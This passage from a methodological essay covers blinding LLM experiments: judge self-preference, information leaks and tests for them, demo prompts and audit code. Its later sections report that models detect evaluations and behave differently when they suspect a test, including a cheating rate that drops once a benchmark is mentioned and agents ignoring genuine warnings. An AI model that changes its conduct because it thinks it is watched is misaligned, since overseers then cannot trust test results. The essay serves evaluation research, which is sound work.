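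Familiar wording seems to explain much of the advantage. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of a text, and on average the judges gave pieces of text from their own family about twice the probability they gave pieces from other families. Allowing for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Hiding the writer's name can't remove this bias, because a judge can favour predictable text without being told who wrote it.

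The models in that experiment are old, but newer judges show similar behaviour. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark for child safety, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were modestly more lenient towards their own families across 7,489 decisions. In a second experiment, Popov had three models write 90 texts and gave them to judges from the same three families. After accounting for the judge's strictness and the writer's quality, GPT marked its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected under a neutral file name, Gemini marked its own 0.55 points higher, and Claude marked its own 0.28 points lower. Crediting the text to the judge's own family instead of a rival added 0.02 points for GPT and 0.16 for Gemini, so most of their preference was present without a label.

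The size of the bias varies between models, and some studies find none. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but that Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Chae and colleagues also had their ten judges score the sets of story elements without labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's sets highly too. After the researchers allowed for such differences and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the preference for a judge's own sets disappeared. Every model in that task chose from the same ready-made sentences, so the judges had no prose to react to. This fits the explanation that familiar wording drives much of the bias.

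In the savings experiment, one model plays the adviser in both frames, so a judge's preference for that model should affect both about equally. The preference matters much more when researchers compare several advisers. Dietz and colleagues suggest keeping one family of models for judging only, or using judges from several families and ignoring the vote of any judge related to the model under test. But ignoring a different judge for each adviser makes some panels stricter than others, so it is better to use the same unrelated judges for all of them.

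### An expected score in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues found an expected score in their own judges' prompt. In their study of moving triangles, the judges rated from 0 to 5 how much intention each description attributed to the shapes. For clips in which one triangle persuades or deceives the other, the prompt included the line "Expected Intent: 4-5", based on a human average of 4.3. The purpose of the study was to compare the models with that human average, and the prompt pushed the models' scores towards it.

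The researchers removed the expected scores and had the same three judges rescore the same descriptions. For the clips about persuasion and deception, the mean intention score fell from 2.46 to 2.31 when the video frames were numbered, and from 2.33 to 2.25 when they weren't. The median scores stayed the same, and so did the human group that the models resembled most in each condition. The other results changed only slightly. With numbered frames, for instance, five of the nine tested models, up from four, attributed the most intention to these clips, less to clips of simple chasing and the least to random movement.

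Zhang and colleagues were lucky that the expected scores in the prompt biased the results against their main finding, which was that the models attribute less intention than people do. If they had found that the models matched people, those scores could have produced the result.

They also checked whether the judges favoured related models. Five of the nine tested models shared a family with one of the three judges, which affected 60 of the 324 combinations of model, clip and judge. Leaving these out didn't change the median intention scores. But removing the expected scores hadn't changed the medians either, although it had changed the mean, so this check could easily have missed a bias of that size.

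The judges still saw the clip's condition label and the summary of its story, as did the people who originally scored descriptions of these clips. Judges need this information only to score how well a description fits the story. When they score intention, the label mostly gives them an expectation. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the scores without the label, so nobody knows how much it affected them. One solution is to collect the two scores in separate sessions and show the label and summary only when judges are scoring fit, but the intention scores would then be less comparable with the published human ones.

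### What a judge misses without the facts

Judges can also be given too little information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system under test retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When given the passages as well, the judge identified a price range in one of them.

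A more capable judge doesn't solve this problem. The researchers gave three judges 1,100 claims and asked whether each was supported by its source document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge catches and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge did far worse without the documents than the cheapest did with them, even though it cost at least ten times as much.

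The missing facts also cause false alarms. On a set of news summaries, a judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences as errors without the original article and 31% with it. In another test, the judge found 366 of the 562 errors that people had marked in a set of answers when it lacked the source, and 514 when it had it. That difference disappeared under a stricter method of matching the errors the judge flagged to the ones people had marked.

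A judge needs the requirements as well as the facts. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge 300 responses and the user's request, but removed requirements such as length, format and keywords to include. A model then revised its responses to follow the judge's comments. The revisions met 28 requirements that the responses had missed, but broke 66 that they had already met. When the researchers told the model to revise without any comments, its responses improved.

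A judge in the savings experiment could make a similar mistake. Suppose the researchers instruct the adviser to state how many savers lost money in each plan. A judge that doesn't know this may count the required statement as pressure. The scoring instructions should therefore say, in neutral words, that the adviser has to report each plan's results.

Extra information can also make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a correct summary written by a person, in addition to the news article, it wrongly flagged 70% of correct sentences, up from 31%. The judge seems to have treated the summary as the standard and flagged anything the summary left out. For questions with a single right answer, giving the judge that answer helped. Giving it the wrong source document was worse than giving it none. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per correct answer with the wrong document,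 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the right one.

These results come from tasks with factual errors, and only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers wrote down and tested met their targets. But all three judges gained a lot from the source documents, and on the 1,100 claims that gain didn't depend on how anyone matched complaints to errors.

### A rule for what to show

A judge should see what the scoring criterion refers to and nothing that merely predicts the score. Researchers can test a piece of information by imagining that it changes while every word of the conversation stays the same. The judge needs the information if the correct score would change, but researchers should withhold it if only the judge's expectations would change.

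The judges don't see the frame label, because changing it from "loss" to "gain" doesn't alter how hard the adviser pushed in a given conversation. The adviser's name, the hypothesis, the expected score and the other judges' scores are hidden for the same reason. The judges do see the plan sheet, because they need it to check claims such as the adviser saying that 2 of every 100 savers lost money in Plan B.

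The necessary information therefore depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | What the judge needs besides the conversation |
|---|---|
| How hard did the adviser push the client towards a plan? | A definition of pressure and any statements the adviser had to make |
| Did the adviser report the plans' results correctly? | The plans' figures |
| Did the adviser ask about the client's needs? | A list of relevant topics, such as age, risk and timing |
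| Did the adviser recommend the best-suited plan? | No judge needed, because a program can check this |

The adviser's plan sheet is written in one of the two frames, so showing it to the judge would reveal the frame. The researchers can instead give the judge a version with both figures for each plan (4 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit, 96 kept all of it). Each plan has to keep the letter it has on the adviser's sheet, because otherwise correct statements would look false.

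Each criterion should get its own judging session, because a judge that has just caught the adviser in a false statement may well give the adviser a higher score for pressure too. The researchers could decide that misleading the client counts as pressure, but then the judge scoring pressure also needs the figures.

The wording of the criterion can reveal the hypothesis. A judge asked "How strongly does the adviser exploit the client's fear of losing money?" learns what the researchers are looking for and will almost certainly give higher scores in the loss frame. The question "How hard does the adviser push the client towards a plan?" applies equally to both frames. A short description of what each score means is safer than a sample conversation labelled "an ideal adviser", which could do the same damage as the extra news summary, because there are many good ways to advise a client.

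### When the conversation gives it away

A transcript without labels can still reveal which model wrote it. Popov mentions a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that language models could recognise their own writing. Even the choice of content can identify a model. Chae and colleagues had ten models pick story elements from the same sentences, then trained a simple classifier on the sets they picked. The classifier named the right model in 50.7% of cases, where guessing would give 10%, although it had no writing style to go by.

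Rewriting the adviser's messages in a uniform style would therefore leave some clues, such as which questions the adviser asks first. But a judge may not use every clue a trained classifier can find. The judges in that study showed no clear preference for their own sets until they saw a label.

Hiding the frame from the judges is harder, because the adviser repeats words from its plan sheet. The researchers could show the judges only the adviser's messages, have a model paraphrase the conversation, or black out the words that reveal the frame, but each method removes part of what the judges are supposed to rate.

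Showing only the adviser's messages hides the client's personal details and keeps a nervous client from influencing the judge directly. But it doesn't hide the frame, since the adviser quotes the figures. It also removes the context a judge needs to recognise pressure. For example, "So shall we go ahead with Plan B?" is polite if the client has just asked for Plan B, but pushy if the client has just refused it for the third time.

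For the other two methods, suppose the adviser in the loss frame says the sentences in the first row below.

| Version | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Original | "22 of every 100 savers lost part of their deposit in Plan A. Do you really want to risk being one of them?" |
| Figures blacked out | "[RESULT] in Plan A. Do you really want to risk being one of them?" |
| All loss language blacked out | "[REMOVED] in Plan A. [REMOVED]" |
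| Paraphrased | "Plan A carries some risk. How would you feel about that?" |

If only the figures are blacked out, the word "risk" still suggests the loss frame. Blacking out all the loss language hides the frame, but it also deletes the question that put pressure on the client. A program that searches for words like "lost" and "risk" would leave in the gain version of that question, which might be "Wouldn't you rather be with the people who kept everything?" The redaction would then remove more pressure from the loss conversations than from the gain ones, which could hide a real effect.

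The paraphrase turns a pushy question into a friendly one. A more careful model might keep the tone, but the researchers would then depend on that model to judge how much pressure the original contained, which is the judges' job. Paraphrasing is more useful when the criterion concerns only content, such as whether the adviser reported the figures correctly. Chae and colleagues used it this way for their research proposals, with a model that wasn't one of the judges. The rewriting model also has to be blind to the frame label, or it could add the bias the researchers are trying to remove.

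It is probably best to give the judges the full conversation and measure how strongly they react to the wording itself. The researchers can write 20 short conversations in which the adviser reads out the plan sheet when asked and applies no pressure, each in a loss and a gain version. If the judges score the loss versions 0.5 points higher on average, that difference comes from the wording. A difference of 0.5 points in the main experiment would therefore be no evidence that the adviser pushes harder. The researchers shouldn't simply subtract 0.5 from every loss conversation, because Popov's results suggest that such reactions vary a lot from text to text.

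The experimenters can also have the judges score some of the real conversations a second time with the figures blacked out. If the difference between the frames remains, the quoted figures alone don't explain it. If the difference disappears, the result is ambiguous, because the adviser may have applied pressure mainly by repeating the figures.

### One conversation at a time

Using a fresh session for each score keeps the judges from noticing the two frames and from comparing conversations with each other. Putting ten conversations into one prompt would be cheaper, but a judge then tends to score each one relative to its neighbours, so a very pushy adviser makes the next one seem mild. Even if every conversation in a batch has the same frame, the judge may spread its scores over the whole scale, which would shrink the difference between the frames. Separate sessions are affordable. Popov's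 first experiment needed 10,944 of them and cost about $36, though the texts were short and the judges replied with a single number.

In pairwise comparison, a judge reads two texts and picks one, so a strict judge and a lenient one can give the same answer. This works well for comparing two advisers if both conversations in a pair use the same frame and the same client. It works poorly for comparing the frames, because a judge that reads a loss conversation next to a gain conversation with the same client can see exactly what differs. The order of the texts also affects the verdict, so each pair needs scoring in both orders. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. Counting a reversed verdict as a tie removes the preference for a position but also discards any real preference the judge had.

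Scoring a text repeatedly with the same judge averages out chance variation, but not the judge's bias. Using judges from different model families helps more, because some of their biases point in opposite directions, as their preferences for their own families did in Popov's second experiment. Averaging their scores doesn't remove a bias they all share. In the same experiment, all three judges scored the same texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when they were credited to a language model than when they were credited to a person.

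## What the tested model can still infer, and when to tell it more

The barriers described so far control what reaches each role, but the adviser may still recognise a well-known experiment or suspect that the client isn't real. Some researchers argue that blinding distorts certain experiments, and that telling the model how the experiment works would be better.

### Recognising a famous experiment

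Suppose a prompt tells a model that it likes two people, B and C, and that B dislikes C. The prompt then asks whether the model's new opinion of B will be positive or negative. The prompt contains no label or hypothesis, but a psychology student would probably think of Heider's balance theory, which says that people feel uneasy when two of their friends are enemies and tend to change one of the relationships. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that all six recent models it tested identified what this experiment was about.

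The audit covered 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. Each model received a simulation's original instructions and then a request to infer their purpose, and three models judged whether the answer was right. On average, they judged 65.2% of the answers right, but the share varied widely between types of experiment.

| Type of simulation | Goal identified |
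|---|---|
| Bargaining over a fixed sum | 95% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91% |
| Persuasion and debate | 71% |
| Opinion dynamics and attitude change | 66% |
| Negotiation in a realistic setting | 54% |
| Cognitive biases in social contexts | 43% |
| Crowd movement | 8% |

Some of these categories contain only 10 to 20 simulations, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern makes sense. Two players dividing a sum of money are playing a textbook game, whatever the researchers call them, whereas a negotiation over a job offer has many ordinary details that don't point to any one experiment. The savings experiment involves both persuasion and a cognitive bias, so its researchers should take seriously the possibility that the model will recognise it.

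The same team's earlier pilot found a recognition rate of 50.8%, and the paper treats the rise as evidence that more capable models recognise more experiments. That may be true, but the pilot covered only 39 papers and used older models such as GPT-4o, so both the experiments and the models differ between the two figures. A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same instructions.

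A bigger problem is that 65.2% probably overstates the share of experiments whose purpose a model would identify unprompted. The models were told that somebody was studying them and were asked whether the instructions replicated a social experiment. After a hint like that, a person who had taken part in a study without suspecting anything might also name the right experiment. However, the models saw only the instructions, and a whole conversation could give them more clues.

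The reasoning a model writes during the experiment is better evidence, because nobody has asked the model to guess. In the balance experiment, agents often mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning when they decided how to treat each other. This shows that the theory came to mind, but not that it changed what they did.

### Does recognition change the result?

*The PIMMUR Principles* repeated the balance experiment in two versions. Both used groups of three Llama 3 70B agents and ran each of 64 possible starting patterns of likes and dislikes ten times. In the original version, the prompt stated who liked whom. In the new one, the agents had different personalities, talked to each other, and had to work out the relationships from the conversation. The groups ended up balanced in 60.7% of the original runs and 34.4% of the new ones.

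The new version changed several things at once, so the researchers also introduced them in steps. Letting the agents describe their opinions in their own words, instead of choosing "positive" or "negative", made almost no difference. Giving them personalities lowered the share of balanced groups by 14 percentage points, and hiding the relationships lowered it by 26. The paper describes the steps as incremental, so the 26 points may include the 14, leaving about 12 for hiding the relationships.

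Even those 12 points may not come from the model recognising Heider's theory. Hiding the relationships removes the clue to the theory, but it also makes the task harder. An agent that hasn't noticed that B dislikes C has no reason to reconsider B, whether or not it knows the theory. The experiment shows that the result depends on stating the relationships, but it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the model no longer recognising the theory.

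A cleaner test would leave the relationships in the prompt and add a false account of what the theory predicts. If the agents then followed the false prediction, their beliefs about the experiment would clearly be affecting the result.

Recognisable instructions don't always produce a different result. In another of the audit's reproductions, agents joined a growing social network and chose friends. The original prompt listed how many friends everyone had, which points to the well-known theory that popular people attract more friends. The new version replaced those numbers with conversations, and the network still had a similar shape, with a few members who had many friends. But with only 300 members in each network, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

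### Believing that it is a test

Evaluation awareness and recognition don't always occur together. The adviser could notice that the plan sheet resembles a textbook example of framing and still believe the client is a real person.

Developers now report on evaluation awareness when they release a model. For some of its audits, Anthropic has an investigator examine the model's internal states as well as its words, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's belief that it was being tested seems connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) quotes the results for four models in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

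The post's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how the belief changed the model's behaviour. A model with a 43% rate could behave much better when it suspects a test, or a little worse. For the earlier Opus 4.8, Anthropic did report "only modest behavioral effects".

Other developers' models show the same tendency. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports, based on work by Neo Research, that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when somebody is evaluating them.

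Searching a model's reasoning for words like "test" gives only a lower bound on how often it is aware of being tested, because a model can be aware of a test without writing it down, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 didn't always put its awareness into words. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could partly distinguish test situations from others using the internal activity of any of six openly available models. The information is therefore present in those models, but this alone doesn't show that they use it.

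### Guessing what the test is for

The most useful evidence on behaviour comes from an OpenAI paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable real use. The test measured whether an agent respects a warning it comes across during a long task. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

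Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the success rate was between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in real use. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because they mistook a genuine warning for an attack and ignored it.

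Those two percentages could mislead, because an unclear warning might cause both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also changed what they told the models. Saying that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the right purpose and naming a wrong one both shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. They caution that they could match test runs to real tasks only approximately and that six models is a small sample.

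Simply mentioning a test can still affect behaviour with other models and tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in a situation that tempted them to cheat and added one line to the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The author describes these results as very tentative, since they came from a couple of days' work. The added line also hints at the test's purpose by mentioning that the benchmark measures behaviour, so it reveals slightly more than the existence of a test.

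*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found a similar effect. A note saying that the task was an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. *Value Leakage* argues that the original bias can't have come from a hidden belief that the task was a test, because a model that already believed this would have had no reason to change its answers. This is a good argument that the models weren't fully aware of being tested, but a model with a vague suspicion might still become more careful once the note confirms it.

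Anthropic weakened the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its audits. The model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions and misuse, but most other results hardly changed, according to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic notes that the same signals might help the model recognise misuse in real life, in which case weakening them would affect more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

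In the savings experiment, the adviser might guess a different purpose in each frame. It might see a sheet that gives the number of savers who lost money as a test of whether an adviser discloses risk honestly, and a sheet that gives the number who kept everything as a test of salesmanship. It would then apply different amounts of pressure because it was trying to pass different tests, and researchers could easily mistake this for a direct effect of the wording.

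### The argument against blinding

Gui and Toubia argue that in some experiments blinding causes the bias. They study simulations in which a language model plays a human participant, such as a shopper deciding whether to buy a product at a given price. Their argument has four steps:

1. A short prompt leaves most of the shopper's circumstances unstated, and the model fills them in, either openly or implicitly.
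2. What it fills in depends on the treatment. As well as the past price, the price of a competing product and the time until the expiry date rose with the current price.
3. Some of these circumstances affect whether the shopper buys.
4. A comparison between prices therefore mixes the effect of the price with the effect of everything the model changed along with it.

Randomising the price can't keep these circumstances the same, because they come into existence only when the model reads the price.

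The deeper problem, in this argument, is that the prompt is ambiguous. "The product is priced at $10" could describe a price the researcher has set or a price the shopper happens to find. Suppose an ordinary shop charges $8 and 40% of its customers buy, while a shop in a wealthy area charges $10 and 50% buy. Somebody who merely sees a price of $10 should predict 50%, because it suggests the wealthy area. If the ordinary shop raised its price to $10, however, perhaps only 30% of its customers would buy. In the notation of causal inference, these are two different quantities:

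P(buy | price = $10) = 50%

P(buy | do(price = $10)) = 30%

The "do" means somebody sets the price without changing anything else. An experiment is meant to measure the quantity with the "do", but a model trained mostly on ordinary text may well estimate the one without it. A more capable model won't solve this by itself, because no model can give two different right answers to the same prompt.

### What happened with 40 products

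Gui and Toubia tested this with 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. They asked GPT-4o-mini 50 times whether it would buy each product at each price, for a total of 22,000 answers. They also surveyed 1,000 people, chosen to represent the American population, and excluded nine who failed attention checks. Each person answered one question about every product, at a randomly chosen price.

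People bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell. This pattern remained when the researchers left out the price of zero, which is a strange case for a model to predict.

This is strong evidence that the simulation failed, but weaker evidence that it failed because the model invented circumstances. The researchers identified those circumstances by asking the model to fill in the blanks. A model that only has to answer "purchase" or "not purchase" may not assume the same things, or those assumptions may not affect its answer. The PIMMUR audit has the same weakness, since a model's answer to a direct question doesn't show what influences its behaviour when it isn't asked that question.

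Stating the missing circumstances can help, but it can also distort the model's choices. Describing each shopper's age, income and so on improved the curve but didn't fully correct it. When the researchers also gave the price of a competing product in the Coca-Cola example, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often don't know what the competing product costs, but stating it in the prompt made it the most noticeable fact in the decision.

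A second test added facts about real people step by step and compared the model's predictions with their choices. With 14 demographic facts, the average error was 0.225, where 0 means that the predicted share of buyers was always right. Adding one relevant fact, a score for how easily each person spends money, reduced the error to 0.097. Further facts about risk, numeracy, attitudes and personality mostly made the predictions worse because they gave the model many irrelevant details to overuse. With all 30 facts, the error was 0.193.

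Gui and Toubia therefore recommend telling the model how the experiment works. In their informed prompt, they state that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error for every model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1% to more than 60%.

For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, but the blind simulation had done poorly to begin with. It did worse than a constant guess, since predicting that half of all shoppers buy every product at every price can never produce an average error above 0.5.

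Training the model further on the survey data helped much more. When the researchers trained it on some product groups and tested it on others, the error fell to 0.134 with blind prompts and 0.113 with informed ones. The advantage of informed prompts was larger when the researchers mixed in irrelevant shopping data from Amazon. The error was 0.233 with blind prompts throughout and 0.120 with informed prompts throughout.

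However, the informed prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from the new role. A third prompt, with the expert role but no mention of randomisation, would show how much.

### When the model should know

Whether to tell the model more about the experiment depends on whether the researchers want to predict how people behave, measure the model itself, or predict how the model will behave in use.

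Experimenters who want to use the model to predict people have good reason to tell it about the experiment. Suppose the bank in the savings experiment wants to know how many real savers would choose the steady plan after reading each version of the sheet. The model is then a forecaster, and the savers are the participants who need to be blind. The experimenters can tell the model that the bank chose the wording at random, so that it doesn't read anything else into the wording.

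The disadvantage is that an informed model may repeat the published result instead of predicting what these savers would do. Framing is a difficult case because the published results vary so much. In a famous 1981 study, Tversky and Kahneman found that people preferred a safe option when the wording stressed gains and a risky one when it stressed losses. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) lists an effect size of 1.05 for that study. Work after 1981 gives values between 0.31 and 0.97 on similar scales. A model that has learned mainly about the 1981 study could predict far too large an effect.

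Researchers also can't assume that a simulated participant will show the human effect. Liu and colleagues had ten models play the participants in 12 human studies, with four ways of describing the participant. For some effects, including framing, the models' answers differed from people's in both direction and size. The best combination of model and description scored 0.29 on a measure of how closely effect sizes matched across all the studies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what unrelated results would give. More detailed descriptions of the participant improved the match for some effects and worsened it for others. The bank should therefore check the forecasts against at least a small sample of real savers.

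If the researchers want to measure the model's own behaviour, the model should normally stay blind. This applies to the savings experiment, because the adviser isn't standing in for a human adviser. Telling the adviser what the researchers are comparing would only add to the demand characteristics that blinding is meant to reduce.

Gui and Toubia's objection still applies to the adviser in a weaker form, because the loss wording may lead it to assume that the bank is less secure. This assumption is a confounder if the experiment tests whether wording matters when the adviser's beliefs about the bank stay the same. But it is part of the effect to be measured if the experiment tests what happens when a bank gives the adviser one sheet or the other, because the adviser will make the same assumption when the bank uses it.

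To predict behaviour in real use, a test has to use a prompt that matches the real one. When testing a bank's adviser, for example, researchers shouldn't mention the experiment or add background facts that the bank's own prompt would leave out. Even a well-blinded test can be wrong about real use in either direction, as when some models respected warnings less often in the test.

### Choosing a remedy

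An unfamiliar scenario makes recognition less likely. For its reproductions, *The PIMMUR Principles* asked GPT-4o to guess the theory behind each prompt and discarded instructions that revealed it. This is a sensible precaution, but the checking model should be at least as capable as the tested model, because a newer model could easily recognise an experiment that GPT-4o missed.

The savings experiment is hard to disguise, because a sheet that counts losses in one version and gains in the other looks like a framing study to anyone who sees both. The adviser sees only one, which makes the purpose harder to guess. The hypothesis is also less familiar than the textbook result, which concerns how people choose between options. An adviser that recognises the framing effect might therefore not guess that the researchers are measuring how hard it pushes.

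*The PIMMUR Principles* also suggests using models trained only on old texts, such as Talkie-13B, which shouldn't know about experiments invented after its training texts were written. Testing such a model could help researchers find out whether an effect depends on the model knowing the literature. They would learn little about a modern adviser, because the two models differ in many other ways.

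Realistic material mainly reduces evaluation awareness. The researchers could base the clients' messages on real enquiries, with incomplete sentences and irrelevant remarks, and give the plans returns such as 3.15% instead of 3%. They would need to repeat this work for new models. According to Infobae, OpenAI has warned that a setting which seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Even simulations based on real conversations can fail if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Realism also doesn't prevent the model from recognising the experiment, because even a genuine plan sheet can resemble material from a famous study.

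Giving the model the same background facts in both prompts addresses the confounding. The researchers can show each version of the sheet to the model in fresh sessions and ask how secure the bank is, how the economy is doing and how experienced the client seems. If only the estimate of the bank's security changes with the frame, both prompts can include a sentence such as "The bank is financially sound and has offered these plans for ten years." One or two facts are enough, and a page of them would give the adviser new things to overemphasise, as the competing price did for the simulated shoppers.

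The simulated client needs less of this, because its profile already fixes its age, attitude to risk and timing in both frames.

### Running blind and informed conversations in parallel

None of these remedies shows whether the adviser's beliefs about the experiment are affecting the result. To find out, the researchers can tell some advisers more than others and compare them. They keep the 600 blind conversations as the main experiment and add smaller groups in which the adviser's prompt includes one of these notes:

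```
Test only:      This conversation is part of an evaluation.

True purpose:   This conversation is part of a study of whether advisers
                push harder when plans are described in terms of losses.

False purpose:  This conversation is part of a study of whether advisers
                explain withdrawal terms clearly.
```

Testing each note on 20 of the clients, in both frames and with five repetitions, takes 200 conversations, or 600 for all three notes. The note must be exactly the same in both frames. The judges shouldn't know that the notes exist, and the program should flag any conversation in which the adviser mentions the study to the client.

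The most important thing to compare is how much each note changes the difference in pressure between the loss and gain frames. If the difference is 1.5 points in the blind conversations and 0.3 when the adviser knows the true purpose, then knowing the purpose reduces the difference, and the blind advisers didn't fully know it. Researchers who ran only the informed version would miss most of the effect.

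If the note with the true purpose changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. Either the adviser's behaviour doesn't depend on what it believes about the study, or the blind advisers had already guessed the purpose. The note with the false purpose helps separate these explanations. If only that note changes the difference, the blind advisers may well have guessed correctly. If neither note changes anything, beliefs about the purpose probably matter little here, unless the adviser ignored the notes or didn't believe them.

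The false purpose also shows how much a note can change the result just by adding text about a study. But it can have its own effect, because an adviser that concentrates on withdrawal terms may apply less pressure in both frames. The comparison therefore uses the difference between the frames instead of the average pressure.

The researchers should decide before they start that the blind conversations provide the main result, and they shouldn't pool them with the informed ones afterwards. Otherwise they could choose whichever set shows the larger effect. For the bank's forecast of how savers will choose, the informed conversations would provide the main result and the blind ones would serve as the check.

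## Testing whether the blinding held

An access table and an allowlist specify what each role should receive, but a bug or a careless log can still let something else through. Five checks can detect such leaks, and it makes sense to run the cheap ones first. The first two need no new conversations, but they do need the frame labels, so the colleague who keeps the key should run them, ideally on a small pilot before anyone pays for 600 conversations.

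### Searching the prompts

The search has to cover the exact text that each model received. Searching only a template with a slot for the plan sheet would miss any revealing text in the plan sheet itself. The orchestrator should therefore save every request when it sends it, including the instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and earlier messages.

For each role, the program uses the access table to find every field that the role is not allowed to see, then searches the saved text for each field's value.

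```
def audit(role, row, sent):        # sent = the exact text of one request
    for name in row:
        if name not in ALLOWED[role]:
            if lowercase(row[name]) in lowercase(sent):
                report(role, row["opaque_id"], name)
```

This search raises false alarms, because "loss" is an ordinary word in a conversation about savings and the adviser's context will contain "61" once the client mentions their age. *Marker strings* avoid the problem. For a rehearsal of perhaps 20 conversations, the researchers put a different random string into each withheld field, such as `mk_7f3a91c2` in the frame label and `mk_e04b6d15` in the best-suited plan. These strings would not otherwise appear, so a single hit in a prompt, a tool's output or a judge's file proves that a withheld field got through, and the string identifies which one.

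The client's profile needs a different kind of marker, because the simulator is supposed to read it and might comment on a string of random characters. An invented fact works better, such as a brother in Tromsø. If the adviser mentions Norway, either the profile has leaked or the client has mentioned the brother without being asked.

A search that finds nothing may simply be broken. The researchers can test it by adding "condition=LOSS" to one prompt on purpose.

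Counting the distinct texts is a useful second search because it doesn't depend on a list. The adviser's 600 starting prompts should contain exactly 12 distinct texts (six plan orders in two frames), each sent 50 times. The two texts with the same plan order should differ only in the last line of each plan. The judges' 1,800 prompts should all be identical once the program has removed the transcripts. These checks would reveal a date in a header or a stray comma in one frame.

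Text search misses paraphrases, such as a client asking for "the lowest return on your list". It also misses words inside images, encoded text, and anything that a model can infer from order or length. It can't catch information that the researchers included deliberately but should have withheld. For example, the judges' prompt in Zhang and colleagues' design included expected scores, which they later removed. No list of withheld fields would have included those scores, because they were part of the design. Somebody should read at least one complete prompt for each role.

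### Guessing from the metadata

The second check tests whether anything besides the conversations' content reveals the frame. A guesser receives only the IDs, the order of the runs and the lengths of the transcripts, and names a frame for every conversation. The guesser can be a person, a language model or a small trained classifier. A classifier should be trained on some of the clients and tested on the others.

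Suppose it gets 330 of the 600 right, which is 55%. If the guesses are independent and the metadata reveal nothing, the standard error of that percentage is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) = 0.0204, or about 2 percentage points.

The result is 5 points above chance, or about 2.4 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, 1% to 2% of the time, so the researchers should look for a leak.

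But each client has ten conversations, and the guesses about them may not be independent. The loss wording might make some clients talk more and others less. A guesser that labels every long transcript a loss conversation would then be right about most of one client's conversations and wrong about most of another's. In the extreme case, if all ten guesses for each client are right or wrong together, there are only 60 independent results. The standard error rises to 6.5 points, and 55% is only 0.8 standard errors above chance. To allow for this, the researchers can calculate the share of correct guesses for each client and treat the 60 shares as the data.

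Lengths can reveal the frame even in a perfectly blind experiment, because an adviser that pushes harder may write more. Researchers should therefore test the IDs and the order alone first. If these predict the frame better than chance, something is wrong with how the IDs were drawn or the runs were scheduled. If only the lengths predict it, the cause could be the adviser's behaviour. The test should exclude the lengths of the adviser's own prompts, since the loss sheet is always slightly longer.

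A score near 50% doesn't rule out a small leak. If the IDs of 12 conversations revealed the frame, the expected share of correct guesses would be only 51%.

### Asking the judges to guess

In the third check, each judge says which frame they think a conversation came from, or answers "don't know". They do this after the program has saved the pressure score. A model judge can answer in the same session, which then ends. Human judges should finish scoring every conversation first, because the question reveals what the researchers are comparing.

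Judges who read the full transcripts will usually guess the frame correctly because the adviser quotes the figures, so their correct guesses are not a failure. Guesses about transcripts with the figures blacked out are more informative, because they show how well the redaction hides the frame.

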